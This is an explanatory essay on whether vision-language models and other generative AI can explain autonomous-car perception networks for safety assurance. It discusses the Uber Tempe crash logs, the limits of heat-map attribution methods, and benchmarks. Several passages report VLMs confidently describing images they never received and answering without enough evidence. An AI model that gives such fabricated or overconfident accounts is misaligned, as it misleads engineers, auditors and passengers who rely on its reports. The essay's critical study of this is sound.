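# Can generative AI make black-box perception networks transparent enough for safety assurance?

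## How a car's perception network works and why its errors are hard to explain

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a car's cameras, lidar or radar into a description of the scene, such as labelled boxes around road users. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, radar with radio waves.) Self-driving cars use these networks to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and lanes. Engineers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels, so they do not write the recognition rules by hand. The trained network often works very well, but nobody can tell from the weights why it labelled one shape a pedestrian and another a bicycle.

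Researchers call such a system a black box. Its developers can print every weight and every intermediate number, but they lack a way to use those numbers to explain why the system produced a particular output. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods that try to provide such explanations. They argued that self-driving cars cannot rely fully on black boxes because such systems were not certifiable for safety at the time.

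Generative AI models, which produce images or text, offer new ways to investigate a perception network's errors. An image generator can redraw a street scene with one detail changed, and a language model can describe a suspected cause of an error. Whether the resulting image or description counts as evidence that a car is safe depends on which part of the car it concerns and whether it accurately reflects how the network works.

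### From a camera frame to a driving decision

A camera frame reaches the computer as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. An object detector maps this grid to a list of detected objects. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), represents each entry as a triple $(b, c, s)$, where $b$ is a box with a position, width and height, $c$ is a class from a fixed set, and $s$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1.

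The detector has two parts. The encoder, or backbone, passes the image through many layers of arithmetic and produces a coarser grid in which each cell holds a long list of internal numbers, or features. The head turns the features into boxes, classes and scores. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an influential detector from 2016, is small enough to follow by hand. It takes an image of 448 × 448 pixels, or about 600,000 numbers, and divides it into 7 × 7 cells. For each cell, the head outputs two candidate boxes of five numbers each (position, size and confidence) and 20 class probabilities. That makes 30 numbers per cell and 1,470 for the whole image. To score a label, the software multiplies the class probability by the box confidence, so a cell with 0.8 for "person" and a box confidence of 0.9 yields "person, 0.72". Several boxes often land on the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps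 the highest-scored one and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

The software can use the score of 0.72 to rank this box against others, but the score doesn't explain the label. If there is a reason a person could understand, it lies somewhere in the arithmetic that turns the 600,000 input numbers into the 1,470 output numbers, and no single feature computed along the way has to correspond to a wheel, a leg or a coat.

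Current detectors work in three dimensions and combine several cameras, but the form of their output has hardly changed. *Foundation4D* (2026) describes a perception model for cars that covers an area of 258 by 216 metres. For each object, the model outputs class scores and a 3D box with a heading and a velocity. Its detector for internal data has twelve classes, including "person", "rider", "stroller" and "trolley bus". It has no class for a person pushing a bicycle, so the detector divides its scores among classes that fit only partly.

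Detections from single frames are of little use to a car until a tracker links them over time, for example by establishing that a box in this frame and a box from a tenth of a second ago are the same object, moving left. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the steps that follow in a classical modular system. A prediction module forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control module converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each module passes a readable result to the next, so engineers can test and replace the modules separately.

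An end-to-end driving model removes some or all of these handovers. Engineers train it as one system to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to 2024, when Tesla replaced the hand-written driving code in its Full Self-Driving software with a single neural network. A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a newer type that takes camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the loss of interpretability as a significant drawback of end-to-end systems because it complicates debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

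The contrast between modular and end-to-end designs is less sharp than the names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many influential end-to-end models still compute maps, object lists or occupied areas as intermediate steps, and train these parts together around the plan. The robotaxi company Waymo has built a hybrid, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The sensor encoder outputs both a readable list of objects and "embeddings", long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, and the part that generates the car's path uses both. An engineer who reads the object list therefore sees a real output of the perception stage, but possibly not everything that shaped the path. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million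 Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this design by warning that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in that verdict, but a system with no intermediate outputs does leave investigators less to inspect.

### What the logs of the Tempe crash revealed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

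Uber's system had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. One lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras sent data to the perception stage, which labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The prediction stage then gave the object a goal that suited its label and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions to forecast a path. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

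| Seconds before impact | Label, and the sensor it came from | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
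| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, partly on the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard, and then to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then, hard braking could not prevent it. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the software's labels were only one of several causes.

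Once an object has a label, an engineer can explain what the software did next in every row of the table. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. At 4.2 seconds the object had just been relabelled a "vehicle", so it had no history and the software treated it as stationary. The label was the same 0.3 seconds later, and the software predicted that the object would drive along its lane. Each relabelling erased the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. People had written these rules and could read them, find the fault and correct it.

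The table does not explain the labels themselves. It records that the lidar data produced "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and "bicycle" at 2.6, but not which features of the data led to each label. One sentence of the NTSB report gives a reason why the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian: she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the system's design did not provide for jaywalkers. This explains the path forecast better than it explains the label. Elsewhere the report describes how the system could forecast a midblock crossing for people away from crosswalks if it continually detected them as pedestrians. Something else must have prevented the pedestrian label. It could have been the bicycle at her side, too few training examples of people walking bicycles, or sparse lidar returns at long range, but the timeline does not show which.

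NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a later test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the newer version labelled the woman correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The sensors had therefore captured enough data for a correct label, and the fault lay in the processing. But the two versions differed in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate a specific cause.

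Uber made the car safer without finding an explanation for the network's error. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Remedies like these, which work around an unexplained error, are some evidence against the view that safety requires an explanation of the network. They are limited, though, because engineers who do not know what triggers an error cannot easily tell where else it will occur.

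### Transparency, interpretability and kinds of explanation

Writers on the subject use terms such as "transparency" and "interpretability" loosely. A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect its code, weights, training data and logs, and interpretable to the extent that they can follow how an input leads to an output. In the Tempe case, Uber's rule about discarded positions was interpretable, since an engineer who read it could predict its effect. A detector whose owner published every weight would be transparent in this sense but still not interpretable. People who speak of making a perception network "transparent" usually want both access and understanding.

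An explanation is an account of why a network produced a particular output, such as "the network labelled this object a bicycle because of the two wheels". A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the network. A familiar example is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a label.

The difference between a faithful and a plausible explanation matters most for safety. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the output. To test whether the explanation about the wheels is faithful, an engineer could delete the lidar points that came from the bicycle, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes. A plausible explanation is one that a person finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In the Uber crash, for example, the labels in the table came from radar and lidar, which send out their own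 signals and do not depend on street lighting. Darkness therefore cannot explain the lidar label of "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, though it may explain why the cameras failed to correct the label. But in the video from Uber's forward-facing camera, the woman emerges from the dark about two seconds before the impact, and many viewers would conclude that the car failed because it was too dark to see her. An engineering team that believed this might have bought better cameras and left the classifier unchanged.

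What counts as a good explanation also depends on who needs it. Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish developers, who need to find faults, from regulators, who need to audit and certify, and users, who need to know how far to trust the car. A plausible sentence may be enough for a passenger, but a developer who acts on an explanation that doesn't reflect how the network produced its output may repair the wrong part.

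### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance means establishing, and continuing to check, that a system's risks are under control. The NTSB treats it as one of four parts of a safety management system, alongside safety policy, risk management and promoting safety within the company, and says it involves continually examining whether existing protections work and whether new risks have appeared. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing midblock. Assurance would have meant turning that information into a requirement, testing the perception and prediction stages against it, and restricting the tests on public roads until the car met it.

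A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Uber's ODD covered mapped routes in and around Tempe at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. A safety case for that domain would have needed a claim that the car recognises people crossing midblock at night in time to stop, with evidence such as track tests that included people pushing bicycles, prams and trolleys. An explanation of the network can also serve as evidence, for instance for the claim that the label "pedestrian" does not depend on a crosswalk being in view, but it supports the claim only if it is faithful. Some vehicle authorities examine such arguments before they grant type approval,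 the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

### The generative models and the three jobs proposed for them

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training, developers add noise to real images in small steps, and the model learns to estimate the noise present at each step (Winter, Vivekanandan and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving*). A text or another image often guides the generation, which makes diffusion models useful for producing counterfactual explanations. These are changed versions of an input that show what would have had to differ for the perception network to give another output. For example, an engineer might ask for the same street and the same woman without the bicycle.

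A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from those before it. It can use only what engineers give it, such as a log of labels and times, and has no access of its own to the camera image or the perception network's internal numbers. It can write a fluent explanation for a mistake even when the log doesn't contain the reason.

Vision-language models (VLMs) learn from images and text together. One kind, the caption-scoring VLM, takes an image and a sentence and returns a number for how well they match. Researchers can use these scores to search a large image collection for "a person pushing a bicycle at night", or to look for concepts (properties that people can name) in what another network has learned. The other kind, the question-answering VLM, feeds the encoded image into a language model and replies in words. Unless engineers connect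 it to the detector, it has access only to the image, so its explanation of why the detector missed a pedestrian is a hypothesis about a different network.

Researchers have proposed three uses for generative models, each needing a different kind of proof. The first is explaining a single output, such as the label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds in Tempe. Engineers can test an explanation by altering the stated cause and checking whether the output changes. The second is finding what many errors have in common, for example that a detector misses people who push things. The generative model only has to suggest the pattern. Engineers can then collect new images that fit it, count the misses and compare them with the misses on similar images that do not fit, so a wrong suggestion wastes some time but does little other harm. Even if the pattern is correct, engineers learn only when the network fails,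 and still don't know what goes wrong inside it.

A monitor on the road checks the network's outputs while the car drives and raises an alarm when they look wrong. Gammelli and colleagues give about 30 frames per second as a typical rate for object detection on a drone, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. Waymo reports that a vision-language model (VLM) alone is too slow for the split-second control of a car and judges space too poorly. The company uses its VLM for slower judgements, such as whether to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire. Simpler monitors can also catch some errors. In Tempe, a few lines of ordinary code that counted label changes could have flagged the object's classification as unreliable more than two seconds before the impact, without explaining why the labels kept changing.

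## The 2024 proposal to make perception transparent with language models

In *How Could Generative AI Support Compliance with the EU AI Act?*, Keser, Shoeb and Knoll (2024) proposed using a VLM, which can answer questions about a street in plain words, to interpret a detector that outputs only boxes and scores. Their paper, from two German universities and the car supplier Continental, is a short review of research from 2022 to July 2024 and reports no experiment. They examined how generative models could help developers meet three requirements of the EU's AI Act (transparency, accuracy and robustness, and monitoring during operation). They class automated driving as high-risk under the Act, though whether the Act binds cars directly is a separate legal question.

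On transparency, they complain that some explanation methods work only for particular kinds of network, others explain an output only after the fact, and many give results that people cannot interpret. As a remedy they suggest multimodal language models, another name for question-answering VLMs, and they list four uses:

- explaining critical decisions in ordinary language as they happen
- answering users' questions about what the car perceived and why it acted
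- describing the system's capabilities and limits to operators and users
- keeping and interpreting logs, so that people can trace decisions later

These uses need different information. To describe capabilities, a language model needs test results, which it can summarise well without knowing how the network works. To interpret a log, it needs the log. To explain outputs in real time or answer "why?", it needs information about what led the network to its output, which neither test results nor a log like the one from Tempe contains.

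### The argument, premise by premise

Keser and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but it needs roughly these steps:

1. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them traceable and explainable.
2. Perception networks are opaque, and existing methods do not explain them well enough.
3. Multimodal language models can give reasons in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions.
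4. The reasons a language model gives are the reasons for the perception network's output.
5. Language models will soon hallucinate (make things up) rarely enough for safety-critical use.
6. So adding a language model makes perception transparent in the sense the Act requires.

The fifth premise is a forecast that hallucination will become less of a problem. Keser and colleagues concede that it currently rules these models out of safety-critical systems, but write that "the concern regarding hallucination is expected to be alleviated in the future". They do not say how rare hallucination would have to become.

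The fourth premise is the weakest, and they never state it. They write that multimodal language models explain "their decisions", which in context means the language models' own decisions. Some of the systems they review do choose the car's path themselves, so those models' explanations are at least about their own output. But they set out to address the opacity of a separate perception network. A vision-language model placed beside that network is itself a post-hoc method, and they criticize existing methods for being post-hoc. It works with any detector only because it has no access to the detector's internals.

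### A missed pedestrian

Suppose a woman steps into the road from between two parked vans at dusk. The detector returns boxes for both vans and for a man on the pavement just behind her, but none for the woman. A VLM given the same frame writes that a woman is stepping out in front of the left-hand van and the car should slow down.

The VLM's sentence is correct, and the mismatch is worth flagging because it reveals a missed pedestrian. Such a miss normally triggers no alarm, and *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, describes these failures as silent because the planning stage receives no sign that anything is missing.

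It does not identify the cause of the miss, because at least three faults would produce the same list of boxes. Each fault needs a different repair.

| Fault in the detector | What engineers would find in its own numbers | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The head scored her just below the cut-off | A "person" box at 0.45, where the software keeps only 0.5 and above | Adjust the cut-off |
| Non-maximum suppression deleted her box | A "person" box at 0.8 that overlaps the man's box at 0.9 | Change the overlap rule |
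| The encoder lost her among the vans | No raised "person" score near her | Use finer features, or train on more half-hidden people |

If an engineer asks the VLM why the detector missed the woman, it may well give the plausible answer that the van hid her legs, but it would give the same answer for all three faults. The VLM's explanation, $V(x, D(x))$, is based only on the image $x$ and the detector's list of boxes $D(x)$. Two detectors, $D_1$ and $D_2$, could return the same list for this image, one because its encoder lost the woman and the other because suppression deleted her box. Since $D_1(x) = D_2(x)$, the VLM would have the same inputs both times and, apart from chance variation in wording, give the same explanation. If that explanation names one specific fault, it is wrong about at least one of the detectors. It remains a hypothesis until engineers test it, for example by running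 the detector on the same street without the van.

### DriveBench and the missing image

The example assumed that the VLM had at least described the street from the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether that assumption is safe in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs about what road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. They tested twelve VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models specialised for driving. Each model answered questions with clean images, images degraded in fifteen ways (such as fog, darkness, a dirty lens and data errors) and entirely black images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, graded the answers and their explanations.

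GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions about prediction and planning when the image was black. Its planning score fell only from 75.8 to 73.2. On multiple-choice questions about how a road user was moving, it got 59.0% right with the image and 59.5% without it, while guessing among the three options would give about 33%. The team compared seven models' accuracy on these questions with and without the image. Four hardly changed, and three lost between 20 and 37 percentage points. Degraded images sharply reduced the accuracy of human volunteers but barely affected most of the models.

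The wording of the questions explains some of this. Questions often named the camera and the object's position in the frame, which is enough for a fair guess about a car's direction. In the source dataset, "going straight" was the right answer to about 79% of questions about the car's own behaviour. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but a model could still guess from what usually happens in traffic, and the automatic grader gave good marks to general advice such as keeping a safe distance. When a question mentioned the fog or the broken camera, several models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell. They could recognise a bad image but seldom mentioned it unprompted.

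A sensible, fluent answer is therefore poor evidence that a VLM used the image, although none of this proves that the model ignores an image when it has one. Passengers or auditors would have little besides the answer to go on.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

Later commercial models showed the same weakness outside driving. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six general and medical benchmarks, four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. They did worse when told there was no image and asked to guess.

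How much accuracy models keep without the image depends heavily on the questions, though. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions whose text does not give away the answer. Open models answered 40–69% of the basic version correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it, so newer models can clearly use an image when the question requires it.

A car's cameras more often capture only part of the evidence a question requires than fail completely. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested how models handle such partial evidence. They paired each question with two sets of real camera views, one with enough evidence to answer and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames needed to judge whether a car is moving. The right response to the second set was to abstain, but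 five open models answered in 30% to 71% of those cases. On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time when it had enough frames, but it both answered correctly with enough frames and abstained without them on only 1% of the questions. After the team retrained two models on such pairs, both answered without sufficient evidence less than 2% of the time on new scenes from the same dataset.

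Two other teams tested models on degraded images. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, turned clear scenes into fog, rain or snow and asked six small open models the same yes-or-no driving questions about both versions. The answers changed in 29% of the pairs on average. That is not an error rate, because some answers should stay the same in any weather, but the models also often gave confident driving advice with no image at all. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that models used the image more than DriveBench had suggested. Artificial glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on questions about objects in the scene from 42% to 30%, so the model must have been using the image. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by about as much as its accuracy fell, which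 suggests that it was nearly as confident as before.

The DriveBench finding therefore still holds in a narrower form. Newer VLMs use the image, but without special training they often answer even when it doesn't contain enough information. These three driving tests covered open models, most small enough to run in a car, and none included the largest commercial systems. The training result somewhat supports Keser and colleagues' forecast that hallucination will decline. It doesn't support their unstated premise, because even a VLM that made no mistakes would be describing the street rather than the perception network.

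### A second observer that explains nothing

The best defence of the proposal is that a VLM could help by catching what the detector misses, even without explaining the detector. A passenger who shouts "pedestrian!" likewise helps the driver without knowing why the driver failed to see her. Separately from their four transparency uses, Keser and colleagues outline such an arrangement, in which a multimodal model detects notable events while the car drives, and developers record them or use them to retrain the detector.

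To catch objects the detector missed, the second observer has to examine the scene independently. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) had already pointed out that a checker that runs only when the detector reports an object can expose false detections but cannot expose missed objects.

The benefit then depends on whether the two systems miss the same people:

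$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{VLM misses} \mid \text{detector misses})$$

In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had three VLMs describe 500 street images recorded by Waymo's cars. GPT-4o left out 22% of the labelled road users and other traffic objects, LLaVA 44% and MiniCPM-V 74%. These are older models, but GPT-4o's rate can serve as an illustration. If a detector misses 10% of pedestrians and a VLM misses 22% independently of the detector, together they miss 2.2%. If the VLM overlooks everyone the detector overlooks, the figure stays at 10%.

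The true figure probably lies between these two, since small, distant and half-hidden people are hard for any camera-based system to detect. Bad weather may make the two systems' errors overlap more. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that blurring an image made eleven open VLMs rely less on the image and more on prior expectations. The observer may therefore rely more on such expectations in fog, when the detector is also more likely to make mistakes.

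The VLM must also indicate where the person is. *BetterCheck* used a prompt designed to produce sentences such as "There are people." In the example with the vans, that sentence would match the detector's box for the man on the pavement, so the software would raise no alarm about the woman. Precise location is still difficult for some models. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B correctly located everything a question required in 43% of cases before extra training, and InternVL3.5-8B almost never did.

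False alarms are the other problem. LLaVA repeatedly reported fire hydrants and parking meters on streets that had none, and *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that VLMs often describe an essential part of an object as visible after that part has been removed from the picture. A VLM that checked one frame per second and wrongly reported a person in one frame out of 1,000 would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

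Monitors that use the detector's internal features may do better than an outside observer. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained monitors to flag photographs in which the detector YOLOv8 had missed someone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people without a monitor. In the photographs a monitor did not flag, it found 69.1% when the monitor used only a general-purpose vision network's features of the image, and 84.5% when the monitor also used YOLOv8's own features. The image's content alone was thus a weak predictor of where this detector would fail. The photographs showed everyday scenes, not driving footage, and in rain, snow and fog the better monitor raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also doesn't identify why the detector missed someone.

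A VLM is easier to justify as a second check after the drive, when it can take minutes per frame and a false alarm only wastes someone's time. Engineers can run it over a fleet's recordings, have people review the frames where its output differs from the detector's, and add the confirmed misses to the test set. They can then use the detector's scores for those frames to find out whether it lost the pedestrian in the encoder, at the cut-off or during suppression.

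## Heat maps and the limits of explaining a network after the fact

A VLM placed beside a detector has only the image and the list of boxes, but an engineer can also use the detector's internal numbers, usually to make a heat map of the image regions that mattered most to an output. (Semantic heatmaps chart named concepts instead of image regions.) In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025) accept that perception will rely on black boxes for now and name heat maps among the practical ways to explain them, but they are more sceptical of explanations written by language models. Heat maps have a longer record than written explanations, and researchers have learned how to test an explanation by studying where heat maps failed.

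### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods in *Grad-CAM*. They designed it mainly for networks that label whole images, but it works for any output with a gradient, including the score of a single box. Take the street with the two vans, where the detector found a man on the pavement with a "person" score of 0.9. An engineer who wants to know what raised that score proceeds as follows:

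1. She runs the image through the detector and keeps the feature maps from a late layer of the encoder. A feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid in which each cell $A^k_{ij}$ records how strongly one learned pattern is present there.
2. For every cell, the software computes a gradient, meaning how much the man's score $y$ (before its conversion to a probability) would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
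3. It averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there were only two feature maps, one for leg-like shapes with a weight of 0.5 and one for long straight edges with a weight of −0.2. A cell over the man's legs holds the values 4 and 1, so its total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the software colours it red. A cell on the edge of a van holds 0 and 3, so its total is −0.6, which the software sets to zero, leaving the cell blank. Real encoders have hundreds of feature maps, and many match nothing people have a name for.

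The method takes little compute, since it needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass to compute the gradients. It is also coarse. The grid had 14 × 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a distant pedestrian might fill only one.

The engineer hopes to see red on the pedestrian. If the red falls on the stripes of a crosswalk instead, the detector may have learned a shortcut by relying on the stripes, which usually accompany pedestrians but are missing when someone crosses elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps exposed a biased dataset and, in human studies, helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same answers. But *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) points out that a red patch shows only a location, not whether the network used the object's shape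 or its texture.

### Maps from networks with random weights

A heat map that highlights a pedestrian looks right even if it has little to do with the detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrawing the maps at each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically.

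Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when the team randomised the network's layers, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM is a sharper version of Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues had offered for fine detail. Both methods produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in any picture and needs no training.

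Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers. However, the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original map almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images these networks did no better than guessing, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An engineer who used this method to debug a pedestrian detector could get a crisp outline of the pedestrian whether or not the network worked.

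The problem extends beyond heat maps. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) fed 300 sentences from film reviews to the language model BERT with random weights. Standard analyses still found several patterns in its internal numbers that predicted whether a review was positive. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every explanation method on a randomised copy of the network, and call passing this test "a very low bar".

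### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A method can pass the randomisation test and still fail to reveal shortcuts engineers don't know about, which is what they most want it to do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in networks so that they knew what the explanations should reveal. One task was to estimate a patient's age group from an X-ray of the hand. The team pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty, and the network learned to predict "pre-puberty" when an image had the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The team counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to a clean image changed the prediction more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

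They then compared heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. On X-rays with the tag, the flawed network's gradient maps scored 0.65 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, but the normal network's maps scored 0.56 even though that network ignored the tag. On photographs of dogs, the flawed network scored lower than the normal one, at 0.71 compared with 0.76. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

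On X-rays without the tag, the two networks' gradient maps differed (similarity 0.37), but a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. All the heat map methods had trouble with the blur, even when the team knew to look for it. Glare and fog may cause the same problem for heat maps of a car's perception network, since they cover much of the frame and have no outline for a map to mark.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. For flawed classifiers, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not the team had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people warier, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures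 how strongly a concept chosen in advance affects an output.

The tests did not include Grad-CAM, and they used X-rays and images of dogs, so the results may not carry over to traffic scenes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts. But its measure compares explanations of flawed and sound networks, and an engineer with a single detector has no sound version to compare it with.

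### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved that some of the most popular methods cannot be reliable in general, however carefully people use them. The theorem concerns methods that give each input feature $j$, such as a pixel, a number $\Phi_j$ for its contribution to the output $f(x)$. It applies to methods with two properties:

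- Completeness: the numbers add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for a baseline $\mu$, such as an all-black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

- Linearity: if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole network.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both. Now suppose an engineer wants to know whether a "person" score rises or falls as a certain pixel gets slightly brighter, and answers from the attribution alone, by any rule she likes. Let sensitivity be her chance of answering correctly for the worst-case network whose score falls, and specificity her chance for the worst-case network whose score rises. The theorem states that

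$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule beats guessing across all the networks in question.

A network that uses only one pixel shows why. Say its score is 0.7 at the pixel's present brightness and 0.3 when the pixel is black. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.4, whether the score is still rising as the pixel brightens or has peaked and is falling. By linearity, the attribution stays the same if the image contains a million other pixels that the network ignores.

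The proof makes two assumptions. First, the pixel can vary around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range the engineer asks about. Second, the family of possible networks is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough to do this.

The theorem covers the worst case, so training might still produce only well-behaved networks in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. The simpler methods, including plain gradients, also performed close to random guessing on the three image datasets. But these image tests covered single pixels, and an engineer usually cares about a region such as a leg or a crosswalk.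 The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a more hopeful result for methods that assign their numbers to groups from the start.

The theorem does not cover every case. Plain gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes, and all the methods work on linear models. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM, because its values do not add up to a difference in output, though that does not make it reliable. Most importantly, an engineer can still change the input and run the network again. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. At 30 runs per second, the test takes 11 minutes, which is too slow while driving but acceptable for offline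 analysis. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels, so in practice engineers need a specific suspicion to test, which they can do with counterfactual images, among other methods.

### Crowded streets and missed pedestrians

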